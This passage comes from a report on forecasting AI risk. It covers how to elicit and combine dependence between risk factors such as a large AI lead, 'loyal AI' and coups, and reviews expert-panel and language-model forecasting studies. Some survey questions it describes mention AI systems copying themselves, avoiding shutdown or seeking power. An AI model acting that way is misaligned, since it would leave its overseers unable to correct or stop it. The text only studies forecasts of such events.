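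The development of advanced AI is a one-time event, so there are no repeated cases from which to estimate how two risk factors depend on each other. Comparing countries, for example by checking whether those with longer AI leads also have more AI in government, measures a different dependence. Fast progress could raise both quantities in every country at once, which would link them strongly across possible futures without linking them across countries.

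### Formats for yes-or-no factors

Converting a conditional probability into a correlation requires the factors' own marginal probabilities. If two risk factors each occur 20% of the time, and a forecaster says that one is two-thirds likely given the other, the hidden correlation is about 0.82. The median rule would wrongly give 0.5.

Asking forecasters directly for a correlation is also awkward, because the range of possible correlations depends on the marginal probabilities. If one factor has a probability of 20% and the other 5%, the correlation can't exceed 0.46 even if the rarer factor never occurs without the other, so an answer of "about 0.5" would be impossible.

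Verbal scales avoid numbers during the interview, but somebody has to assign numbers to the words. One seven-point scale runs from a very strong negative relationship to a very strong positive one, with neighbouring points a third apart in rank correlation. Engineers who study operators' mistakes use a different scale, from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. It converts each label into a number K and calculates

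P(B|A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1).

| Label | K | P(B\|A) if P(B) is 20% | P(B\|A) if P(B) is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero dependence | infinite | 20% | 1% |
| Low | 19 | 24% | 6% |
| Medium | 6 | 31% | 15% |
| High | 1 | 60% | 51% |
| Complete | 0 | 100% | 100% |

"Low" dependence raises a 20% probability to just 24% but a 1% probability to about 6%. The 40% in the four-factor example falls between medium and high dependence. Forecasters who use these labels should see the resulting percentages, because some may not expect "low" to mean a sixfold increase.

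### Asking about extremes through their causes

Few people can say directly how likely one extreme is given another. Arbenz and Canestraro, whose method Werner and colleagues describe, split the question in two. The expert lists the important causes of an extreme value of the first quantity and judges how likely each cause is to be present if that extreme occurs. The expert then judges how likely the second quantity is to be extreme given each cause. The estimate is

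P(Y extreme | X extreme) ≈ Σ P(Y extreme | cause) × P(cause | X extreme).

In this example, a lead of more than four years and AI running more than 70% of state functions each have an invented probability of 1%. The forecaster thinks of three ways such a long lead could arise.

| Cause | Chance it is behind the long lead | Chance that AI runs over 70% of state functions, given this cause | Product |
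|---|---|---|---|
| One company automates its research years before its rivals | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| The government merges all the leading projects | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| A war cuts rivals off from advanced chips | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products sum to 20%, so the probability of both extremes is 1% × 20%, or 0.2%. That lies between the Gaussian copula's 0.13% and the t copula's 0.29%. Actuaries who tried the method found it easy.

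The sum is right only if the causes don't overlap. If a war would usually prompt the government to merge the projects, treating the two as separate causes counts some futures twice. The method also assumes that the long lead has no further effect on the risk once the cause is known. If the company with the lead could use it to take over ministries, the 20% in the first row is too low.

An event that gives a rare outcome a substantial chance must also be rare. If the probability that AI will be put in charge of 70% of state functions is 1%, and a merger would have a 30% chance of causing this, the merger can't have a probability above about 3.3%. A forecaster who thinks a merger is 10% likely must be including milder mergers, and should either narrow the definition or lower the 30%.

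### Experiments on question formats

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six formats for asking about dependence in two experiments. Asking for a correlation directly gave the most accurate answers, and participants found it less difficult. The answers were always mathematically coherent and varied less than correlations calculated from the other formats. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth in accuracy and were among the least coherent, while joint probabilities were the least accurate. Werner and colleagues add that the participants were business students with some statistical training, who judged pairs such as height and weight or a share price and a market index.

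This result seems to count against scenario trees and Bayesian networks, which use conditional probabilities. But it may not apply to AI risk, because the students were familiar with the quantities and could have seen data on them. In a related pilot study, Clemen and Reilly asked 58 students about three pairs of financial returns whose correlations over the previous 20 years were 0.95, 0.74 and 0.17. Forecasters have no comparable data on loyal AI and failed oversight.

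Werner and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Revie and colleagues compared several ways of eliciting dependence between pairs of quantities, such as male and female life expectancy. Asking participants what they would expect for one quantity after learning the value of the other gave the most accurate results and no incoherent answers. Asking how much their uncertainty would shrink was less accurate, and often produced a zero or negative correlation when the true one was positive.

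For Bayesian networks, Zagorecki and Druzdzel tested questions about one cause at a time. Participants experimented with three causes that could trigger the anti-gravity properties of an invented rock, observed what happened, and then estimated the probabilities in three formats. Direct estimates of the conditional probabilities were the least accurate. The most accurate estimates came from leaky noisy-OR questions, which ask how likely the effect is when one cause is present and every other possible cause is absent, including those outside the model.

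In the coup example with a noisy-OR gate, a forecaster would give a 30% chance that loyal AI alone produces an attempt. The analyst wouldn't need to remove the leak from that answer, because the question already excludes it. But the experiment supports this format only for causes that act independently, and the causes of a coup may not.

Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested exceedance questions with 14 graduate students and researchers. The participants judged how sulphur dioxide emissions from five groups of power stations in Alabama relate to fine particles in the air. For the first exceedance question, they estimated how often particle levels were above their median when one group's emissions were above theirs. Later questions added further groups, until the participants had to imagine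 all five above their medians. The alternative was to estimate one rank correlation directly and then judge the others as ratios to it.

Half the group used exceedance questions for a model built from the real data and ratios for an altered version, in which one correlation was negative. The other half did the reverse. For the real data, the average error in the estimated correlations was 0.23 with ratios and 0.43 with exceedance questions. For the altered version, the errors were 0.46 and 0.49, so ratios had almost no advantage when the relationships no longer made physical sense. When Morales-Nápoles and colleagues compared each person's complete set of correlations with the true set, they found no significant difference between the formats.

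For the real data, errors in the exceedance answers tended to grow as the questions added conditions. A scenario tree has the same problem, since its last branch requires the probability of an attempt to seize power given three other events.

### Scoring judgments of dependence

A forecaster who is good at estimating marginal probabilities may be poor at judging dependence. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues scored participants on both. The dependence score is 1 minus the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two joint distributions are, so a perfect answer scores 1. In one group, the participant who scored best on single quantities would have received all the weight in a combined forecast of those quantities, but scored only 0.12 and 0.09 on dependence.

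Weighting people by their dependence scores beat equal weighting in all four combinations of model and format. The combined score rose from 0.66 to 0.95 in one case, but only from 0.74 to 0.76 in another. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-off for including people that gave the best result on the same questions they used to measure the gains. A fair test would choose the cut-off on one set of questions and measure the gain on another.

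A later study of rainfall shows how much equal weighting can underestimate dependence. Eight experts estimated how often the amount of rain in Rotterdam exceeded its 95th percentile, 6 millimetres, in periods when the rain lasted longer than its 95th percentile, four hours. Other questions used medians instead. The true rank correlation between duration and amount was 0.62. According to Werner and colleagues, equal weighting gave 0.26 from the questions about extremes and 0.33 from those about medians, while weighting by dependence score gave 0.58 and 0.61.

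The expert who scored best on extremes did not score best on medians, so an analyst who cares about tail probabilities should test experts on extremes. If no test is possible, the analyst can still use more experts and more methods. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging correlation estimates across either can improve accuracy, though each addition helps less than the one before.

### Biases and remedies

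People often confuse P(A|B) with P(B|A). Doctors, for instance, have mistaken the chance of a positive test given a disease for the chance of the disease given a positive test. Forecasters can make the same error about coups. Suppose the probability of an attempt to seize power is 5%, the probability of loyal AI is 20%, and 80% of attempts would involve loyal AI. The chance of an attempt given loyal AI is then 0.05 × 0.80 / 0.20, or 20%. A forecaster who answers 80% has reversed the question, and the mistake is detectable because the answer can't exceed 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. Smaller mistakes can stay below this ceiling, so it is safer to use counts and ask for both conditional probabilities.

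Some people also take "and" to mean "and then", and give a conditional probability when the analyst wants a joint one. Asked for the chance of a large lead and loyal AI, they might say 40% instead of 8%. The analyst can again catch this by comparing the answer with the probability of each event, since the two can't occur together more often than either occurs alone.

Forecasters can also break the same rule through the conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes a description more convincing even though it makes it less probable. In an experiment by Lagnado and Sloman, most participants thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had more than one heart attack than to have had more than one heart attack at all. Similarly, a detailed account of a leader who gains an AI lead, installs loyal robots and ignores the courts can seem more probable than "someone attempts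 a coup". Forecasters can guard against this by first estimating the probability of the shorter description and then the fraction of those cases that include the extra details.

People also tend to give higher conditional probabilities when they see a causal story. Tversky and Kahneman asked 165 participants whether a girl is more likely to have blue eyes if her mother does, or a mother if her daughter does. The two are equally likely if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. Only 75 participants said so, while 69 chose the daughter and 21 chose the mother. Werner and colleagues caution that confusion about the wording may explain part of the result. To counter this tendency, they suggest asking for alternative scenarios and including experts with different backgrounds. For example, a forecaster who can easily imagine a large lead producing loyal AI should also describe a decade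 in which a large lead doesn't produce it.

Illusory correlation is the belief that two things are linked when the data show no link. Chapman and Chapman found that clinicians saw links between symptoms and personality traits that were absent from the evidence. Fiction and scenario exercises could have the same effect on AI forecasters. Their writers combine large leads, disloyal AI systems and weak institutions because the combination makes a good story, so a forecaster may remember many cases of all three together without having any evidence that they are correlated.

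A related mistake is to count only the cases in which both events occur. In an invented set of 100 countries, 32 have both emergency rule and weak courts, 48 have only emergency rule, 8 have only weak courts and 12 have neither. Courts are weak in 40% of the countries with emergency rule (32 of 80) and in 40% of those without it (8 of 20), so the two are independent. Forecasters need all four counts to see this, because the 32 cases alone could suggest a strong link.

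Biases can also make dependence look too weak. People often revise their beliefs less than new evidence warrants, which supports Carlsmith's worry that conditional probabilities stay too close to marginal ones. But when they predict one quantity from another, they tend to treat an imperfect link as nearly perfect. If they are told that the lead is at its 90th percentile, they might put the share of AI-run state functions near its own 90th, even though a correlation of 0.5 implies only the 69th. An analyst therefore can't correct for bias by raising or lowering every answer by the same amount.

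Training before the interview should include practice questions with known answers. It should also explain that "given that" only restricts attention to the cases in which something occurred, and does not mean "because of".

### "If we observe A" and "if we bring about A"

The question "How likely is loyal AI if one company has a large lead?" could refer to observing a lead or intervening to create one. In the common-cause network, the probability of loyal AI is 40% if we observe a lead and 20% if we intervene to create one.

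An analyst can use wording to distinguish observation from intervention. For observation, the forecaster imagines learning in 2037 that a large lead occurred, but not why. For intervention, the forecaster imagines that a government in 2027 gives one company enough chips to secure a large lead, and that the decision reveals nothing else about the world. The method of intervention matters because a lead created by merging rival projects under a defence ministry might affect the army's AI quite differently from one created by a subsidy.

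Scenario trees and copulas need the first kind of answer, while policy decisions need the second. Knowing one answer barely constrains the other. In the table of 1,000 decades, a large lead occurs without intervention in 200, of which 80 have loyal AI. Forcing a lead changes nothing in those 200, but it could result in loyal AI in none, some or all of the remaining 800. The probability of loyal AI after forcing a lead could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 88%. The forecaster's causal drawing narrows this range, and asking both questions tests whether the drawing matches the forecaster's numbers. Someone who draws no arrow from the lead to loyal AI, directly or through other events, should answer 20% to the intervention question, the same as without the intervention.

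### Applying the findings to AI

The coherence rules apply to any subject, because they are arithmetic. The biases probably carry over too, since researchers have found them in students and working professionals. The ranking of question formats is much less certain to hold for AI. Asking for correlations directly worked well when people knew the quantities and had statistical training. Weather forecasters became good at judging correlations after frequent feedback, but people forecasting AI risks may wait a decade to learn a single outcome.

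Forecasters would learn slowly even from a large test. Suppose a forecaster judges 50 unrelated pairs of short-term AI questions, and the first event in each pair has a 20% chance. It will occur in about ten pairs. If the second event has a 40% chance in those cases, it should occur about four times, compared with twice at 20%. But even at 20%, there is a 12% chance that it occurs four or more times in ten cases. AI forecasting panels can therefore use such questions to find people who are badly wrong, but not to rank those who are roughly right. Tests on pairs also reveal little about how someone judges three or four rare events together.

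For risk factors like those in the example, the evidence doesn't favour one question format strongly enough to rely on it alone. An analyst could ask a forecaster for conditional counts, which the models can use directly, and later ask the same forecaster for the joint probability without showing the earlier answers. If the conditional answer implies that a pair occurs together 8% of the time and the direct answer is 5%, the common-cause network puts the chance of all four factors at 2.6% using the first figure and 0.55% using the second. If the forecaster can't choose between the two answers after seeing this, the analyst should report both results.

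## What AI forecasting studies have learned from conditional questions

Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts and skilled forecasters how particular events would change their views on AI risk. Its questions mostly concern extinction, mass deaths and democratic backsliding, not the four factors in the example. But the answers show which probabilities forecasters can already provide for a common-cause network and which are still missing.

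### Measuring how informative a question is

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for early events that would reveal the most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. From May 2022 to October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions). Interviewees named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their forecast of extinction. Each interview produced a conditional tree, a simplified Bayesian network that ends in the extinction question. The researchers turned the events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters rated most of the questions that passed a first filter, and 11 experts rated a few each.

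The ratings measure a question's value of information, which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to move the ultimate forecast. For a question C and an ultimate question U,

VOI = P(C) × K(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × K(P(U|not C)).

K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between a new forecast q and the current forecast p:

K(q) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

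A question's value is zero if its answer does not change the forecast. The maximum is the value of learning the answer to U itself, which is −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p). McCaslin and colleagues report each value as a percentage of this maximum, because people who start with a very low forecast could otherwise never give a high rating.

In the four-factor example, let U be an attempt to seize power, with a probability of 20%, and let C be a large AI lead. An attempt has a 40% probability with a lead and 15% without one. K is 0.1046 for the first of these forecasts and 0.0084 for the second, so the value of information is

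0.20 × 0.1046 + 0.80 × 0.0084 = 0.0276.

Learning whether an attempt will happen would be worth 0.5004, so the question about a lead is worth 5.5% of the maximum. A question about the speed of AI progress, whose answer moves the forecast to 60% or 10%, is worth 21%.

The values of dependent questions can't simply be added together. Learning whether loyal AI fills key posts is also worth 5.5% of the maximum, but learning both answers is worth 8.9% rather than 11%, because both events are partly evidence of the same fast progress.

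### A ninefold advantage

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference between the interview and platform questions was not statistically significant.

Some of the interview questions' advantage probably comes from how the researchers selected questions for the comparison. They chose most of the interview questions after a quick first round of ratings, partly by the same eight superforecasters, but chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. Platforms also don't select questions for how informative they are about extinction.

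Among questions resolving by 2030, both experts and superforecasters rated one about "administrative disempowerment" the most informative. The answer is yes if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of 1% of the population for a year or keep 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. The question overlaps with the loyal AI factor, although its criteria don't require the AI to serve a particular leader.

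The superforecasters' high rating came almost entirely from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% probability but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For that person, the question scored 25% of the maximum. The other seven would barely have changed their forecasts on average. Without that one person's answer, the question's average falls from 3.6% to about 0.5%, and the ninefold advantage shrinks to about sixfold.

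With so few participants, no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant. The method also takes a lot of work, and experts who were happy to give an hour-long interview were much less willing to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. They also note that there is little evidence on whether people make accurate conditional forecasts. Many of their superforecasters first gave answers above the ceiling on conditional probabilities described in the last section.

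### Forecasts for every combination

A follow-up survey came closer to what a model of dependence needs. Seven superforecasters considered four of the events: administrative disempowerment, cheap extinction-level pathogens, over a million deaths caused by AI with an ineffective response, and an AI that its developers shut down for seeking power. For each of the 16 possible combinations of these events happening or not, the forecasters gave the probability of that combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. A spreadsheet showed them the overall extinction risk that their answers implied.

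On average, the group put the risk of extinction at 0.94%. This estimate rose about tenfold if all four events occurred and fell to about a third if none did. The group gave a 2.8% chance that both the pathogens and the mass deaths would occur. The superforecasters had put the pathogens at 39% in the main survey and the mass deaths at 6% in a supplementary one. If the two were independent, the joint probability would be about 2.3%. This suggests at most a weak positive dependence, though the figures come from separate surveys.

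McCaslin and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the combinations and the risks of extinction separately, so the averages don't show whether the people who thought a combination likely also thought it deadly. An analyst would need to keep each person's answers together to find out, as with SaferAI's experts.

Two of the seven had raised their overall forecasts about fourfold since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. They may have changed their minds because of events since the survey or because of the exercise itself. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the exercise could change a forecast. Someone who starts with a 10% forecast estimates the risk with and without one related event, and finds that the answers imply an overall risk of 13%.

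The post suggests counting such a shift as part of the question's value, but this can give a high value to an uninformative question. Suppose the forecaster starts at 10% and ends up at 13% whether or not the related event occurs. Learning whether it occurred would not change the forecast, yet comparing 13% with the original 10% gives the question 1.4% of the maximum value. That would have placed it among the five best questions in the superforecasters' ratings. An analyst should ask for a revised overall forecast before calculating the value.

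### Why two camps stayed apart

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The participants searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

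Several answers together might close more of the gap, but the institute did not ask how the questions were correlated. Its report notes that AI is more likely to be found seeking power in a world where AI can also write and deploy other AI. If the answers are strongly correlated, learning ten of them may close little more of the gap than learning one.

### The 2026 expert panel

The institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them about catastrophes under different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

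The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Experts attributed a median of about two-thirds of the catastrophe risk to AI if progress is rapid, and 30% if it is slow. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If so, an analyst cannot treat AI and those other dangers as separate routes to catastrophe and add their probabilities.

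Experts considered smaller harms much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2035. Multiplying the two gives a 31% chance by 2035, although the product of two medians need not match any one expert's view. The median expert also expected reported US cybercrime losses in 2031 to be $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

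On a question about government oversight, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because the question covered only first releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

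### Is the 25% for democracies a quantile?

The index that the Forecasting Research Institute used classes only two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without assuming any particular speed of AI progress, the median expert expects that number to stay about the same through 2040, but sees a roughly 25% chance of four or more if progress is rapid. The institute also reports a 5% chance of five or more in that case.

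These figures don't show how much rapid progress raises the risk, because the first is a central forecast and the others describe the upper tail. A forecaster whose median is two could still give up to a 50% chance of four or more. To measure the increase, an analyst would also need the chance of four or more under slow progress.

The 25% also looks like a quantile. For the question on restricting AI releases, the institute reports the years by which the median expert sees a 25%, 50% and 75% chance. For cybercrime, it reports the loss that has a 25% chance of being reached. The round 25% and 5% fit this pattern, so experts may have given the 75th and 95th percentiles of the number of authoritarian states, with median answers of four and five.

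If so, the 25% is a lower bound. Because counts are whole numbers, a 75th percentile of four means that the chance of four or more is at least 25%, and it could be 35% or 45%. An analyst who enters 25% in a probability table could understate the risk considerably.

Taken at face value, the two figures are no evidence that democracies would tend to fall together in a rapid world. If each of the eight democracies independently had a 12% chance of turning authoritarian, at least two would do so 25% of the time and at least three 6% of the time. Equal chances are unrealistic, since EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) describes full democracies as extremely stable and reports a deterioration in the United States. But if four of the eight each had an independent 25% chance and the rest had none, the probabilities would be 26% and 5%, which also fit the two figures.

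### Filling in a common-cause model

Forecasts for rapid and slow progress are the numbers that a common-cause network needs for each effect. To see what is still missing, suppose that rapid progress has a 20% probability and that progress is otherwise slow. Take the panel's 5% and 1% for a catastrophe by 2050. For two more large democracies turning authoritarian, take 25% in a rapid world and an invented 5% in a slow one. If the two outcomes are independent within each world, the chance of both is

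0.2 × 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0029, or 0.29%.

That is almost twice the 0.16% that results from multiplying the overall probabilities of 1.8% and 9%. But it depends on the assumption that the two outcomes are independent within each world, and nothing in the panel's published answers supports this. Without that assumption, the chance of both outcomes can be anywhere from 0 to 1.8%.

It would also help a great deal to ask how likely a catastrophe is if progress is rapid and two more of these democracies have turned authoritarian. If the answer is 10% instead of 5%, the chance of both outcomes rises from 0.29% to 0.54%. With four outcomes, the institute could ask for the probability of each of the 16 combinations in each scenario, as McCaslin and colleagues did without scenarios.

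Each expert's answers would also help. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The experts who expect catastrophes may also expect democracies to fail, but separate medians can't show that.

### Votes are not probabilities

An overall forecast also requires a probability for each scenario. An early survey seemed to provide these, with 23% for rapid progress, 28% for slow progress and the remaining 49% for moderate progress. If the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 under moderate progress lies between the risks under slow and rapid progress, these probabilities give an overall risk between 1.9% and 3.9%.

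The weights, however, come from a question about what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The institute reported the average prediction for rapid progress as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a predicted share of panelists is not the probability of a scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, used the example of a volcano to explain it in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Nearly all volcanologists will agree on whether the volcano has erupted by 2050, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might predict that 100% of them will report one.

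The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out what a careful respondent should answer. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected vote is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

That is the best answer because the institute scores predictions by squared error. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome, 20%.

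By the same arithmetic, a respondent who holds those views of the panel and predicts a 23% vote must think rapid progress is only about 4% likely. In the four-factor network, lowering the probability of fast progress from 23% to 4% lowers the chance of all four factors from 3.0% to about 0.6%. Respondents probably interpreted the question in different ways, and one superforecaster said he had misread it, so no formula can recover their real beliefs from the published average.

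The institute corrected the wording of its report, which now gives the 23% as a predicted share of panelists. Its researchers defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote produces a number against which to score forecasts. One of them, Ezra Karger, added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. Both replies are fair, but neither provides a weight for a model. titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a separate question that the institute can score.

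Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. A network would have the same ambiguity, because forecasters who imagine different slow worlds give probabilities for different conditions.

Scenario weights can also go out of date faster than conditional forecasts. In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these mathematical problems in September 2026. After such news, an analyst can raise the weight on rapid progress and keep the forecasts for each scenario, unless the news also changes what the analyst expects to happen under rapid progress.

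### Conditional pairs and markets

Forecasting platforms often ask conditional questions in pairs, one about how likely U is if C occurs and the other about how likely U is if C doesn't occur. Once it is known whether C occurred, the platform voids the question whose condition failed and scores the other when U is resolved. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the platform Metaculus turned four of the study's most informative events into such pairs, with extinction by 2100 as the outcome. Conditional markets work the same way, except that traders bet money and get their stakes back if the condition fails.

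Market prices have to obey the multiplication rule, or traders can make a riskless profit. Suppose bets that pay $1 cost 20 cents for a large AI lead, 40 cents for loyal AI given a large lead, and 12 cents for both. The conditional bet is refunded if there is no large lead. The first two prices imply that the third should be 8 cents. A trader can sell the bet on both for 12 cents, buy the conditional bet for 40 cents, and sell a promise to pay 40 cents if there is no large lead, which is worth 32 cents. Without a large lead, the refund covers the promise. With one, the conditional bet pays $1 if loyal AI follows, which is what the trader owes on the bet on both. The trader keeps 4 cents in every case.

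Forecasters have less incentive to think hard about unlikely conditions, because a conditional question is voided if its condition does not occur. Suppose a forecaster believes the answer to a conditional question is 40% but carelessly enters 20%. Under a squared-error score, this mistake adds 0.04 to the expected penalty if the condition occurs. If the condition has only a 5% chance of occurring, the expected addition falls to 0.002. An honest answer still gives the best expected score, but spending the hours it might take to work one out improves the score very little. Tail risks depend on such unlikely conditions, for instance that three of the four factors have already occurred.

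Distant outcomes weaken the incentive further. At 3% interest, a dollar that a market will pay in 2100 is worth about 11 cents in 2026, and nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct. McCaslin and colleagues propose a partial test that doesn't require waiting for the outcome. Once the 2030 questions resolve, researchers could ask the same people for new forecasts and check whether they changed their minds as much as they had predicted. This would test how well people foresee their own reactions, but not whether either forecast was right.

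### Conditional forecasts are not policy effects

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead policymakers. For example, a hypothetical law on AI oversight might halve the risk of a coup at every threat level. But if legislators mostly pass it when the threat is high, the forecast risk of a coup could be higher if the law passes than if it doesn't.

| Threat | Probability | Chance the law passes | Coup risk without the law | Coup risk with the law |
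|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Low | 70% | 20% | 2% | 1% |

Passing the law regardless of the threat would lower the risk of a coup from 7.4% to 3.7%. But a well-informed market would put the risk at 6.7% if the law passes and 3.7% if it doesn't, as if the law made coups more likely. The market's prices would measure the law's effect only if something unrelated to the threat, such as a lottery, decided whether it passed.

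The panel's forecasts need the same caution. The panel put catastrophe risk five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, but a government that slowed AI down might not reduce the risk by that much. The forecasters did give a causal reason for the difference, which is that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. However, worlds with rapid progress may also differ in ways that a slowdown might not change, such as fiercer competition between countries.

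In some studies the condition is a measurement. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* (2025) reports that the median expert would raise their estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI achieved certain test results, such as matching expert teams on a virology test. Test results make it easy to tell whether the condition holds. But they only reveal dangerous abilities, so preventing anyone from running the test would not make an epidemic less likely.

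Asking about a package of policies comes closer to asking about an intervention. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 risks in a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations". The experts' estimates of the likelihood of catastrophic harm stayed above 10% for five risks, including power centralization, and above 5% for the other 19. If the probabilities were exactly 10% and 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 78% assuming the risks were independent, and could be anywhere from 10% to 100% without that assumption.

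### Language models as conditional forecasters

A language model can answer thousands of conditional questions, and SaferAI already uses one to simulate experts. Models may also help to choose the questions. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* reports that participants in a small 2023 forecasting tournament rated questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative, on average, than questions written by people.

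More recent research has tested whether models' probabilities are consistent with each other. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short records from which they had to infer a hidden condition, such as whether a news source was careful. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability of an event, the probability of each possible condition, and the probability of the event under each condition. The last two sets of answers imply an overall probability for the event, which should match the first answer. An analyst could check a model's answers about fast progress and loyal AI in the same way.

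The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, missed by an average of less than two percentage points. When the records stated every number needed for a simple calculation, all seven models had average gaps close to zero, though DeepSeek V4-Pro had persistent gaps on a few items that stated every number. The gaps generally grew when models had to turn words such as "usually" into probabilities and combine several linked claims. On the hardest items of this kind, the average gaps for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were equivalent to about 15 and 19 points for a probability near 50%. Questions about AI risk factors are more like these harder items than the ones with stated numbers.

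Asking a question in different words and averaging the answers only partly fixes incoherence. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large coherence gaps on average, but GLM's varied mostly with the wording, so averaging would shrink them, while Gemini's tended to persist across wordings. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence.

In every model, the larger the gap between a direct answer and the implied answer, the further the direct answer tended to be from the truth, so an analyst can still use large gaps to find suspect answers without knowing the correct ones. Small gaps are less informative, since GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were, on average, about four times as far from the truth as from its own implied answers.

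*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses the trader's test from the market example. It treats a model's stock market forecasts as prices and calculates the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Forecasts were less coherent when the events had many logical links, even for models that did well on simpler forecasts. A model may therefore struggle to give coherent values for all 15 closely linked probabilities in the four-factor tree.

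Other benchmarks that Potash cites test whether models can calculate answers from a Bayesian network described in text. Coherence checks can't measure the separate skill of supplying the network's probabilities. For example, a model would be coherent if it gave loyal AI a 20% chance overall and the same chance whether AI progress was fast or slow, but it would be treating loyal AI as independent of the speed of progress.
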